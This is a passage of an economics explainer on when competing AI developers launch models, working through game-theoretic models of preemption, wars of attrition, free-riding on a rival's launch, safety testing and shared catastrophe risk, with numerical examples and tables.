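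This option persists for much the same reason as joint late adoption. A firm that starts research puts its rival in danger of losing the patent, so the rival soon starts too, and the leader gains little. Weeds compares the firms to distance runners who stay in a pack because the others would match any early sprint.

Unlike joint late adoption, this kind of waiting does not require existing income that a rival could take away. The firms in the patent model earn nothing before they start, but a rival's discovery would destroy their option, and that threat is enough to make them respond quickly.

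Both developers are more likely to delay when uncertainty is greater, when they discount the future more heavily, or when a rival is less likely to succeed quickly. Irreversibility makes waiting more valuable, but it can also make the leader's advantage last longer, so its overall effect on delay is ambiguous.

For AI launches, the option to wait may be worth less than the size of the investment suggests, because developers spend heavily on training before they decide when to launch and can update or withdraw a model afterwards. The option matters mainly for effects of a launch that can't be undone, such as long contracts, damage to a reputation or methods revealed to rivals. It doesn't protect a developer from a disaster that a rival's launch would inflict on everyone, which is why waiting has so little value in Tan's model.

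### Telling the explanations apart

Silence from two developers fits all three explanations, and it also fits two models that aren't ready. What happens around the first launch is more informative. An analyst can take the evidence in this order:

1. Estimate when a lone developer would launch, using quality and discounting alone. If that date has not passed, the delay needs no further explanation.
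2. Ask whether a lone developer with the same finished model would still wait for news about demand, costs or regulation. If so, uncertainty is the likely reason. Launches should then follow such news, and delays should lengthen when the outlook becomes less certain.
3. See how the first launch affects the other developer. If it loses customers and rushes out a model it already had, the two were probably waiting together. If it gains by copying or undercutting the leader, they were probably in a war of attrition.
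4. Check whether anything set off the first launch. Joint waiting ends when a condition that both can observe is met, for example when the cost of running the model has fallen far enough. A war of attrition can end on a day when nothing else has changed.

For listed companies, the rival's share price on launch day offers a rough measure of the third step. It should fall after joint waiting and rise in a war of attrition. But a successful launch can also reveal strong demand for everybody's products, which would raise the rival's price in either case.

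Two launches in the same week are weak evidence of waiting, because preemption can also produce clusters when there are three or more developers, as Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler found. A cluster well before the date a developer without rivals would choose points to preemption. One well after that date points to joint waiting or to news that reached every developer at once.

### When the wait is too long

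Joint late adoption at the best common date leaves both firms better off than a rush, so any harm from the delay falls on customers. In a war of attrition, waiting also hurts the developers. If the first to launch gets 10 and the second gets 15, they could toss a coin, have the loser launch immediately and expect 12.5 each, compared with 10 each if they wait for random lengths of time.

The follower could also pay the leader 2.5, perhaps as a licence fee for what it copies. Both would then earn 12.5 whichever launched first, so neither would have a reason to wait for the other to launch first.

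Customers also lose from the wait. If a launch would bring them benefits worth 20, and they discount at the same 5% a month, the expected wait reduces the value of those benefits by 4. Neither developer counts this loss when it decides whether to wait another week. In a model by Mariotti that Hoppe describes, the first adopter reveals a technology's quality to everyone else, and there is a positive chance that no firm ever adopts it.

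The delay in the patent model is also inefficient. With the standard deviation at 35%, two cooperating firms would start one project when the patent was worth about 588 and the second when it was worth about 2,060. Rivals start both at 994, so the first project begins too late and the second too early. Weeds shows that the cooperative plan is also best for society if consumers' gains are proportional to the value of the patent.

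This analysis assumes that an earlier launch would benefit the public. If the launch could harm people who have no say in the decision, a delay may be worthwhile even if it wastes the developers' money. A war of attrition can also prolong a dangerous activity. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found that when firms learn only after a lag that a rival has decided to stop development, each would like to stop second, and both may continue past the point where they would prefer to stop together.

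## Launching when nobody knows whether the model is safe

Developers that do not know whether their models are safe learn something from tests before launch and more from what happens after one of them launches. Qi's model leaves out this uncertainty, but Choi and colleagues put both kinds of learning into a game between two firms. Depending on the game's parameter values, both firms rush, both wait, or one launches while the other waits to see what happens.

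### Two firms and two periods

Each firm has a finished model that is either safe or unsafe, and neither firm knows which. Each model is unsafe with probability p. A safe model earns 1 in each period that its owner has the market to itself. An unsafe model causes a catastrophe in the period it launches, and the firm pays a liability of L. The harm to society, D, may be much larger than L.

In period 1, each firm launches or waits. A launch reveals for certain, by the end of the period, whether the model is safe. The firm then keeps selling a safe model or withdraws an unsafe one, which stops the harm.

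A firm that waits spends period 1 testing its model. The test never flags a safe model as unsafe, and it catches an unsafe one with probability β (beta), which measures the test's quality. The firm then decides whether to launch in period 2. It knows its own test result but not its rival's, and if the rival launched in period 1, it has seen the outcome. Period 2 counts δ (delta) times as much as period 1, so a δ above 1 can represent a longer second period.

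The two models may share a flaw, because developers build on similar methods. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how closely their risks match. At ρ = 0, the safety of one model is independent of the safety of the other, and at ρ = 1 both are safe or both are unsafe. The probability that both are safe is (1 − p)(1 − p + ρp). With p = 0.2, that is 0.64 at ρ = 0, 0.72 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.80 at ρ = 1.

Firms that launch in the same period split the market equally, and each takes half of the profit or liability. If a firm launches a safe model alone in period 1, it keeps the share s, which is above one half, when its rival launches.

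The immediate payoff from launching alone in period 1 is (1 − p) − pL, which is positive when p is below 1/(1 + L), or about 17% when L = 5. Below that threshold both firms launch in period 1, which also maximises their combined profit. Competition can distort the timing only when the immediate payoff is negative, so that a firm launching early accepts a loss in period 1 for the sake of period 2.

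### Getting ahead and being left behind

A firm has two possible reasons to make that sacrifice. One is to secure the leader's share by launching early while its rival waits, which Choi and colleagues call the preemption incentive. The other is to avoid being left with the follower's share when its rival is launching, which they call fear of missing out.

Both are easiest to see when tests are perfect (β = 1). A firm that waits then learns as much about its own model as it would by launching, and it runs no risk. All that an early launch can bring is a larger share of the market in period 2. That matters only if both models are safe, since otherwise the firms never share the market. The gain from preemption is therefore

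δ(1 − p)(1 − p + ρp)(s − 1/2).

The gain from launching is the same whether the rival waits or launches, because moving from one half to s is worth as much as moving from 1 − s to one half. But a firm that launches alone bears the whole immediate loss, while two firms that launch together bear half each. So a firm launches against a waiting rival if the gain exceeds the loss, and against a launching rival if the gain exceeds half the loss.

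Take p = 0.2, L = 5, δ = 2 and ρ = 0.5. The immediate payoff is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. Each firm earns 0.88 if both wait and 0.78 if both launch, whatever the leader's share. The other payoffs depend on s:

| Leader's share s | Gain from preemption | Payoff from launching alone | Payoff from waiting while the rival launches | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.288 | 0.968 | 0.592 | Both launch |
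| 0.60 | 0.144 | 0.824 | 0.736 | Both launch, or both wait |
| 0.55 | 0.072 | 0.752 | 0.808 | Both wait |

At s = 0.70, each firm does better by launching, whether or not its rival does. Both therefore launch, and each ends up 0.10 worse off than if both had waited. This race to the bottom occurs whenever s is above about 0.64.

At s = 0.60, if both firms plan to wait, neither gains by launching alone, because that yields 0.824 instead of 0.88. But a firm that expects its rival to launch will launch too, because launching then yields 0.78 and waiting yields 0.736. Waiting together and launching early together are therefore both equilibria, as they are for any s between about 0.57 and 0.64 with these numbers. In the second equilibrium, each firm launches only because it fears the other will, and a believable rumour about a rival's launch date could trigger the early launch.

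People seem to respond to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This supports the general idea that rivalry changes how much risk people accept. It is weaker evidence for the second equilibrium, because there nobody is behind and each firm reacts only to what it expects its rival to do.

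The result that both firms launch also depends on the halved liability. Halving makes sense if claims come from individual customers, because a firm with half the customers faces half the claims. It makes less sense for a catastrophe that a single misuse could cause. If a firm with an unsafe model instead pays the full 5 whatever its market share, launching alongside a rival is worth 0.28 rather than 0.78. At s = 0.70 only one firm then launches, and at s = 0.60 both wait and the fearful equilibrium disappears. Before using this model to predict a rush, an analyst should therefore check whether a firm's liability shrinks when a rival also launches.

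### Letting the rival take the risk

When tests are imperfect, a developer can learn about safety from a rival's launch without taking the risk itself. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) gives an example from aviation. Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

Under perfect correlation (ρ = 1), a rival's launch tells a firm everything about its own model. Let p = 0.27, β = 0.85, s = 0.70, L = 5 and δ = 2. The four payoffs are:

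| What happens in period 1 | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both launch | 0.420 each |
| One launches | 0.402 to the firm that launches, 0.438 to the firm that watches |
| Both wait | 0.355 each |

A firm earns more by launching than by watching if its rival waits, but less if its rival launches. So exactly one firm launches, and the other enters in period 2 if nothing has gone wrong.

When both developers wait, their payoffs are low because the tests are fallible. If the shared technology is unsafe, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the two tests misses the flaw and a catastrophe follows in period 2. A lone developer with the same model would need only one test. Its payoff would be 1.06 from waiting and 0.84 from launching early, so it would wait.

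The game does not determine which firm launches first, and each would prefer that the other did, as in a war of attrition. The payoffs also allow an equilibrium in which each firm launches with probability 72%, so both launch 52% of the time and neither does 8% of the time. Both firms can therefore launch even if one or both hoped to free-ride, meaning to benefit from the other's experiment without sharing its risk.

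In this example free-riding costs the firms nothing, because their combined profit is 0.84 whether one or both launch. It becomes costly when the risk is slightly higher:

| Probability unsafe p | Equilibrium in period 1 | What maximises combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.265 | Both launch | One or both launch |
| 0.265 to 0.279 | One launches | One or both launch |
| 0.279 to 0.310 | Neither launches | One or both launch |
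| Above 0.310 | Neither launches | Neither launches |

At p = 0.29, for instance, the firms would earn a total of 0.68 if one launched and 0.62 if both waited. But the firm that launched would get only 0.25, while the other would get 0.43. Each would get 0.31 if both waited, so neither launches. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

A firm can also free-ride when the two models have nothing in common and neither firm would learn anything from the other's launch. If the rival launches and its model proves unsafe, the rival withdraws and leaves the whole market to the firm that waited. This prospect alone can make both firms wait too long when failure is likely and the leader's share is close to one half.

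### Similar technology and better tests

Firms are more likely to rush when their technology is similar, because a head start is valuable only if the rival later has a safe model too. If the risks are unrelated, the rival may drop out and leave the other firm with the market anyway. A firm with a safe model almost certainly faces a rival with one too if the risks match. In the perfect-testing example with s = 0.64, the gain from preemption at ρ = 0 is 0.179, less than the immediate loss of 0.2, so the firms might still wait. At ρ = 0.5 the gain is 0.202, and both launch.

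When tests are imperfect, similarity also makes a rival's launch more informative, which strengthens the temptation to wait and watch. Choi and colleagues found that more similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely where one can occur, and generally makes insufficient entry more likely where that is the risk.

A firm that trusts its own test enough has no reason to wait and watch its rival. Suppose p = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and L = 5, and a firm's test finds nothing wrong while its rival's launch ends in disaster. With β = 0.9, the clean test lowers the probability that the firm's model is unsafe from 20% to 2.4%, and the rival's failure raises it to 13%. That is below the break-even level of 17%, so the firm launches anyway. With β = 0.8, the probability after the same two results is 23%, and the firm stays out. When β = 0.9, the rival's experience would not change the firm's decision, so the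 firm gains no useful information by waiting for it. An early launch by the rival then only gives the firm more reason to launch too.

Better tests make waiting more attractive, because a firm that launches in period 1 never uses the test. But they do not always reduce the problem. The next table keeps the other assumptions of the free-riding example and lowers p to 0.22.

| Test quality β | Combined profit if both launch | Combined profit if both wait | Equilibrium |
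|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.95 | Both launch |
| 0.95 | 1.24 | 1.35 | Both launch |
| 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.56 | Both launch, or both wait |

Improving the test from 0.85 to 0.95 creates a race to the bottom because the firms act exactly as before, even though both would now be better off if both waited. With a perfect test, both firms might wait, but this is not guaranteed.

At p = 0.29, better tests first create insufficient entry and then remove it. One firm launches at β = 0.80. Neither launches at β = 0.85, although a launch would raise their combined profit. At β = 0.90, neither launches, and that is the best outcome for them jointly. Better testing therefore weakens the incentive to launch early or leaves it unchanged, but it does not necessarily bring the firms' choices closer to what is best for them jointly.

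### How the outcome changes as the risk rises

For the general case, with imperfect tests and imperfect correlation, Choi and colleagues set both L and δ to 1. At low p, the possible distortion is a race to the bottom. As p rises, it becomes insufficient entry and then disappears. Under the formulas, when s = 0.70, the first change occurs at a p of about 58% and the second at about 73%. At still higher risks, no firm launches in period 1, which also maximises their combined profit.

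These probabilities are very high because the assumed liability is no larger than one period's profit. With L = 1, even a one-period launch breaks even at a risk of 50%. The order of the outcomes is more informative than the percentages. But each range of p shows only which distortion can occur for some combination of test quality and correlation, so a particular pair of firms need not pass through every stage. In the free-riding example, a rising p leads to insufficient entry without a race to the bottom first.

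The ordering also assumes that when both firms launching and both firms waiting are equilibria, the firms wait, which is the outcome they prefer. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can produce a rush at risk levels where the general result predicts insufficient entry. This can happen even when the two models are unrelated.

Choi and colleagues model price competition as a small reduction in profit per customer. Both firms then have less reason to launch early, but waiting also becomes even better for their combined profit. In the cases they examined where a race to the bottom was possible, price competition widened the range of conditions that produced one.

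### When a rush is bad for society

A race to the bottom leaves both firms worse off, but society may still gain from it because customers benefit from having a safe model earlier, and the firms do not collect all of that benefit. Let C be the customers' gain for each unit of profit. In the perfect-testing example, an early launch by both firms gives society 0.8 × (1 + C) in extra benefits and causes 0.2 × D in expected harm.

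If C is 0.5 and the firms pay for all the harm they cause, so that D is 5, the rush leaves the firms 0.2 worse off in total but society 0.2 better off. If D is 20, the rush leaves society 2.8 worse off. The case for preventing a rush therefore depends on the harm to people outside the firms. A well-chosen liability rule could make the firms take that harm into account.

Choi and colleagues show that once D is large enough, society does best if neither firm launches in period 1, provided period 2 does not count for too much. Under these conditions, a race to the bottom harms society as well as the firms. The single launch in the free-riding example maximises the firms' combined profit, but with C at 0.5, society would be better off with both firms waiting if D were above about 9.

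With perfectly correlated risks and tests that catch half of unsafe models, the condition on period 2 sets a limit of 1.33 on δ. Above that limit, greater harm oddly strengthens the case for launching early. If the firms launch early, any catastrophe is confined to period 1, because they then withdraw the model. If they delay, a flaw that the tests miss does its damage in period 2, which counts for more. This reasoning makes sense only if harm shows quickly and stops when the firm withdraws the model.

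### Launches that nobody can undo

An early launch is worth much less as an experiment if the firm cannot withdraw a model that proves unsafe. With p = 0.2, L = 5 and δ = 2, a lone developer expects to earn 1.4 from an early launch that it can reverse. If it cannot reverse the launch and must pay the liability again in period 2, it expects to lose 0.6. The rush at s = 0.70 would also disappear, because a firm there gains only 0.088 by launching ahead of a waiting rival, while the second round of liability would cost it up to 2.

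However, irreversible harm deters a developer from rushing only to the extent that the developer bears the loss. Harm that continues after the developer has borne its share increases society's losses but doesn't change the firms' incentives.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a provider can withdraw a model it hosts on its own computers, but nobody can recall the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, once other people have copied them. Commey therefore counts irreversibility against releasing weights, separately from ordinary misuse.

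Customers' habits can also make a hosted model hard to withdraw. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) suggest in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that removing language models from secondary schools may be impossible even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. In their model, the sectors of an economy choose when to switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back.

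### Harm that takes years to appear

Acemoglu and Lensman also drop the assumption that harm shows at once. If the technology is dangerous, the disaster arrives at a constant hazard rate h, and every quiet year makes people a little more confident that it never will. Starting from a probability p, the probability that the technology is dangerous after t quiet years is

pe^(−ht) / (pe^(−ht) + 1 − p).

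They illustrate their model with a starting probability of 20% and a hazard rate of 5% a year. A year without harm lowers the probability only to 19.2%, and ten such years lower it to 13.2%. A developer that watched its rival's launch for a year would therefore learn almost nothing about harm of this kind, and a clean record would be a poor reason to launch its own model.

The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. In their illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay sacrifices little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

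No firm in this model is trying to get ahead of another, but firms still adopt too quickly because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. A developer with no rival might launch too early for the same reason.

The case for going slowly depends on how people learn about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge arrives with time, regardless of how much people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only through use, and wider use reveals them sooner. His model has two periods and a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each.

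Suppose that use brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 6, and that the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. With no prospect of learning, the planner should adopt AI if the probability of harm is below 16.7%. If use reveals harm and adoption is reversible, full adoption is worthwhile up to 27.5%, because the planner can stop after bad news. (Some of the manuscript's printed formulas contain algebra slips, so the figures here come from its underlying payoffs.)

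When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing favours a partial start, whether the planner would otherwise adopt fully or not at all. At a 15% probability of harm, the planner should adopt at 57% of full scale in the first period, whereas without learning it would adopt fully. At 17%, it should adopt at 49%, whereas without learning it would not adopt at all.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
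|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The table gives Gans's results for how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption. Choi and colleagues' model includes both, since testing is lab learning and an early launch is learning by doing. Which matters more depends on the harm. Gans argues that a laboratory can detect a product's direct effects but may miss the effects of people changing their behaviour in response, as students might once AI can do their assignments. A developer could therefore have a high β for one danger and a very low β for another, a difference that would be lost in a single figure for test quality.

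Learning over a longer period also changes the argument about free-riding. Keller and Rady studied several players who try out the same risky technology, which fails at random times, more often if it is bad. Each player is tempted to let the others experiment. But if one player experiments for a while without failures, everyone becomes more optimistic, so the others start experimenting too and the first player learns from their results.

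Because of this, players will experiment at levels of risk that would stop a player acting alone, even though being first brings no market advantage. In Choi and colleagues' game, a pioneer can't benefit in this way, because by the end of period 1 its own launch has shown whether its model is safe. When harms appear slowly, the game may therefore overstate how long developers will wait for a rival to go first.

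## Adding a danger that all developers share

In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm loses only from a catastrophe that its own AI causes, and a rival with a safe AI keeps selling. But some disasters would end every developer's profits, whoever caused them. Waiting then protects a developer less, because a rival's mistake can ruin it too. A developer that takes a risk also endangers its rivals' profits, which it has no reason to consider. A larger shared danger makes developers more careful in some models and has no effect in others, depending mainly on what one developer's restraint would achieve.

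### Giving up safety for speed

Armstrong and colleagues were the first to state this problem formally, in a 2013 report that became a journal article in 2016. In their model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random from between 0 and μ (mu), and the team whose capability minus safety level is highest builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, everyone suffers a disaster.

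In the model, a team's enmity represents how much it dislikes losing. It is the harm from a rival's safe success divided by the harm from a disaster, with both harms measured relative to winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning is worth more to it than losing by its enmity times the safety level. But the team already had a chance of 1/n of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk x of ruining everything. The gain and the loss balance when

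safety level = μ / (n × enmity),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1, the probability of disaster is:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |

Extra teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win, so each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters. The reward for getting ahead does not shrink in the same way. (In a version where each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners.)

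If a disaster becomes twice as bad while winning and losing stay the same, enmity halves. The columns also show that, with five teams, two such doublings reduce the risk from 80% to 20%. A worse disaster makes these teams more careful because each can make its own AI safer. No team can prevent an AI from being built, however, since in this model somebody always wins.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replace the safety level with a budget that each firm divides between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and with a higher risk of disaster.

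They also find a critical market size, above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner too. As an invented example, suppose safe AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it and a disaster gives every firm a payoff of −4. With few firms and a 10% risk of disaster, the winner expects 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If more firms enter and the risk rises to 25%, the winner expects 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. A firm that lets a rival win at the same risk expects −1, so it still prefers to win.

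An article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, gives Dziuda's explanation that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. The same reasoning could lead a firm to race as hard as it can while asking for rules that bind the whole industry.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a small market and reduce it in a crowded one.

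Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the haste comes from ignoring the harm to rivals and how much from wanting to win. Three labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. With a discount rate of 0.25% a month and no prize for arriving first, a lab would therefore accept another month of delay if that lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0075, three times the discount rate. (The cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazard rates.)

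At the speed Gan assumes for racing labs, a month's delay would lower it by 0.083, about eleven times as much. Labs' disregard for the harm to rivals cannot explain why they refuse that trade, so the contest for the prize must account for most of the pressure. This conclusion depends on the assumed speed. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that labs would put half their computing power into research, rather than estimating it from their behaviour.

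### Launching now or waiting to learn

In these three models, developers give up safety to reach a powerful AI sooner. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study a decision more like a launch. Two states compete for a lasting advantage from a new technology, such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can use the technology immediately or wait, and a state that waits may learn to use it more safely.

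Knowledge has three levels, and each period a state below the top level has a fixed chance of moving up one. A state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, which carries a high risk of a disaster that harms both states. From the second level, it can instead choose a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level, the technology is perfectly safe, and a state that uses it wins the contest. The winner gets 0, the loser gets minus its enmity, and each side loses 1 in a disaster.

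Suppose both states are at the second level and neither plans to act before reaching the third. Each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is half its enmity. If one state's using the weaker version once has a 20% chance of ending the contest, including a 1% chance of disaster, it avoids 20% of that expected loss, or 0.1 × enmity, but adds an expected loss of 0.01 from disaster. The state is therefore better off waiting if its enmity is at most 0.1, provided the powerful version is too dangerous to be tempting. Both states wait for the safe version only if losing is at most a tenth as bad as the disaster.

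A close contest is sometimes safer than an uneven one. If enmity is moderate, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up, so catching up raises the risk. If enmity is high, a state that is behind uses its less advanced technology at once, despite the danger, as long as it has a reasonable chance of winning. Catching up would then lower the overall risk, because the state could compete just as effectively with a version it understands better. A state too far behind to win by cutting corners may not try.

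Safety research can also make disaster more likely. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version has a disaster risk below about 17% per use, both states always use it. Above 17%, the state that is behind holds back. Above about 20%, the leader holds back as well, and the two use only the weaker version if they draw level. Lowering the most powerful version's risk from 21% to 16% therefore raises the chance that the contest ends in disaster. A much larger reduction would lower that chance.

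These results describe the equilibrium with the least risk, so states that fail to coordinate on it could do worse. Most of the results also hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. When the danger is shared, states have one more reason to rush, which is to win before the other side causes a disaster.

### How far two firms will develop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far competition will push two firms to develop a technology when every advance risks permanently ending both firms' profits. Each firm's technology rises by one level a month until the firm stops development for good, and each firm sees immediately when the other stops. The hazard rate of this loss depends on the more advanced firm's level. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard rate falls to zero and they keep earning profits.

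If a firm's rival has already stopped, developing for a short time dt raises all the firm's later profits by a proportion g × dt, where g is the percentage gain in profit from a month's development. It also brings a chance h × dt of losing all those profits. The firm should continue as long as g is greater than h. The discount rate does not affect this decision, because the gain and the loss are both proportions of the same future profits.

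For an example, let the firms divide a fixed total profit according to their technology. A firm at level t with a rival at level t′ gets the share

e^(0.2t) / (e^(0.2t) + e^(0.2t′)).

Let the hazard rate be 0.01t a month, where t is now the higher of the two levels. In the formula, g is 0.2 times the rival's share, because a firm can gain only the customers it does not already have.

The upper bound comes from two firms at the same level. Each has half the market, so g is 0.1, and the hazard reaches 0.1 at level 10. Suppose both firms are still developing at that point. If one stops, the other sees it and has nothing to gain from continuing, so it stops too. So the first firm can end the danger and keep half the market permanently. Continuing would not be worth the risk even if the rival stayed at the same level, and it is even less worthwhile if the rival keeps advancing. Development therefore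 cannot go beyond level 10 in any equilibrium.

The lower bound comes from a firm whose rival is stuck at level 0. Its gain is

g = 0.2 / (e^(0.2t) + 1),

which equals the hazard at level 5.2. Whichever firm stops last faces a rival at level 0 or higher. A more advanced rival holds more of the market, so there is more to win from it, and the last firm will go to at least 5.2. The two could stop earlier only by stopping at the same moment, but then either would do better to continue alone.

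Development therefore stops somewhere between about 5.2 and 10. The probability of a disaster before then is 13% at the lower bound and 39% at the upper bound.

In this example, the outcome is the upper bound. Suppose one firm stops at level 5. Its rival continues to about 7.5, which leaves the first firm with 38% of the market and a 75% chance of avoiding disaster. To a very patient firm, that is worth 28% of the market's total value. If both firms instead stop at level 10, each gets half the market with a 61% chance of avoiding disaster, which is worth 30%. Waiting is also better at every other level below 10, and heavier discounting strengthens the case for it, so neither firm wants to stop first.

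The firms gain nothing from this development, because total profit is fixed and each firm ends with the same half share it would have had at level 0 without any risk. Fudenberg and Koh describe the lower bound as the point where a monopolist would stop, but their monopolist has a rival that stays at level 0 and still holds customers. In this example, a firm with no rival would already have the whole market and would never develop further. Even the lower bound is therefore higher than is best for the firms jointly.

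### Checking the bounds

The example meets the conditions behind both bounds. The hazard never falls as technology advances, and a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from developing further. As a firm moves ahead, that gain minus the hazard falls steadily, so the difference crosses zero only once. Since no share exceeds 1, total profits are finite.

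One of the paper's examples uses the same share formula, multiplied by a prize that can grow with technology, but its hazard grows exponentially instead of linearly. With a fixed prize and a hazard that starts at 0.02 and reaches 0.1 at level 10, the bounds are 5.6 and 10, so the shape of the hazard makes little difference here. In another example, firms choose how much to produce and better technology lowers their costs. The bounds are then very close, at 0.51 and 0.59.

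The size of the danger and the intensity of competition matter more:

| Assumptions | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.2 | 10 |
| Hazard twice as high, at 0.02t | 3.4 | 5 |
| Market share twice as sensitive to technology, with 0.4 in place of 0.2 | 4.9 | 20 |

Doubling the hazard makes the firms stop so much earlier that the probability of disaster at the upper bound falls from 39% to 22%. When customers respond more strongly to technology, the upper bound rises a lot. It is not a forecast, though, because the firms may stop well below it. In one equilibrium between very patient firms, the first stops at about 7.3 and the second at 10.

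The same argument gives an upper bound for more than two firms. With n equal firms, g is 0.2 × (1 − 1/n), so the bound rises to 13.3 with three firms and 16 with five. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, having more competitors allows more risk, here because each firm has a smaller share of the market and more to take from the others.

The upper bound also holds only if a firm knows that its rival will see it stop and respond sensibly. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, or the firms trust each other's rationality too little, neither may ever stop.

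### When the size of the disaster drops out

The hazard matters in *Racing to Ruin* because a firm that stops at the upper bound also stops its rival. Tan reaches the opposite conclusion about AGI, that the cost of a shared disaster has no effect on when players launch. Let V be the value of safe AGI, I the cost of launching it, D the cost of the disaster to each player, p the probability unsafe and s the leader's share. Then

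L = s(1 − p)V − pD − I

F = (1 − s)(1 − p)V − pD.

The term pD is the same in both, so it disappears from the difference:

L − F = (2s − 1)(1 − p)V − I.

Suppose the winner takes everything, V is 100, I is 10, D is 1,000 and p is 20%. Leading is worth −130 and following −200, so leading is better by 70. If D rises to 10,000, leading is worth −1,930 and following −2,000, and the difference is still 70. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players launch at an expected loss. A larger D widens this region because it raises the value of AGI at which a launch breaks even but not the value at which leading beats following.

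The algebra is correct, but F is the payoff from waiting only if the rival launches. If the rival also waits and neither ever launches, each gets 0. The next table gives one player's payoffs when D is 1,000, assuming that if both try to launch, each is equally likely to be first.

| | Rival tries to launch | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player tries to launch | −165 | −130 |
| Player holds back | −200 | 0 |

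A player should launch if it expects its rival to launch, and hold back if it expects its rival to hold back. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both launch and one where both hold back, and both players prefer the second. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who catch a stag only if they all cooperate. D affects the choice only in the second column, where it is the deciding factor.

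*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when holding back together is an equilibrium. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the probability of disaster has to be above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The threshold does not depend on how much a player would hate to lose, because a player that trusts its rival to hold back does not expect to lose. In the numerical example, which includes a launch cost, the threshold is 8.2%.

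Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. In a nuclear standoff, a country that does not strike first can expect peace to continue, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. For AGI, Tan instead assumes that the rival will accelerate by default. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, considers players who can still choose whether to race. According to Tan, the paper finds that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two results therefore differ mostly because of their assumptions about the rival.

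Tan's assumption is more reasonable if safety research steadily lowers the risk, as it does in the model. Once p falls below 8.2%, a launch is profitable even if the rival would hold back. Each player can foresee this and wants to launch just before the other, so their planned launch dates can move much earlier, to a time when p is still high and both expect a loss. A promise to wait until AGI is safe enough can therefore fail even though both would benefit from keeping it.

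But this undercutting requires a rival that can launch a moment later, before the risk falls. Suppose instead that if one player holds back, its rival will launch a month later, after more safety research. With D at 1,000, the player compares a payoff of −130 from launching now with the expected loss from a disaster next month, so it should hold back if the extra month brings the risk below 13%. With D at 10,000, the threshold rises to 19.3%. D affects the decision again because a worse disaster makes it worth waiting for a smaller reduction in risk.

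D also matters if restraint by one developer slows the others. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can credibly commit to more safety makes its competitors slow down. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partially, so restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule binding all of them. It still removes some of the danger, so the lab takes that danger into account.

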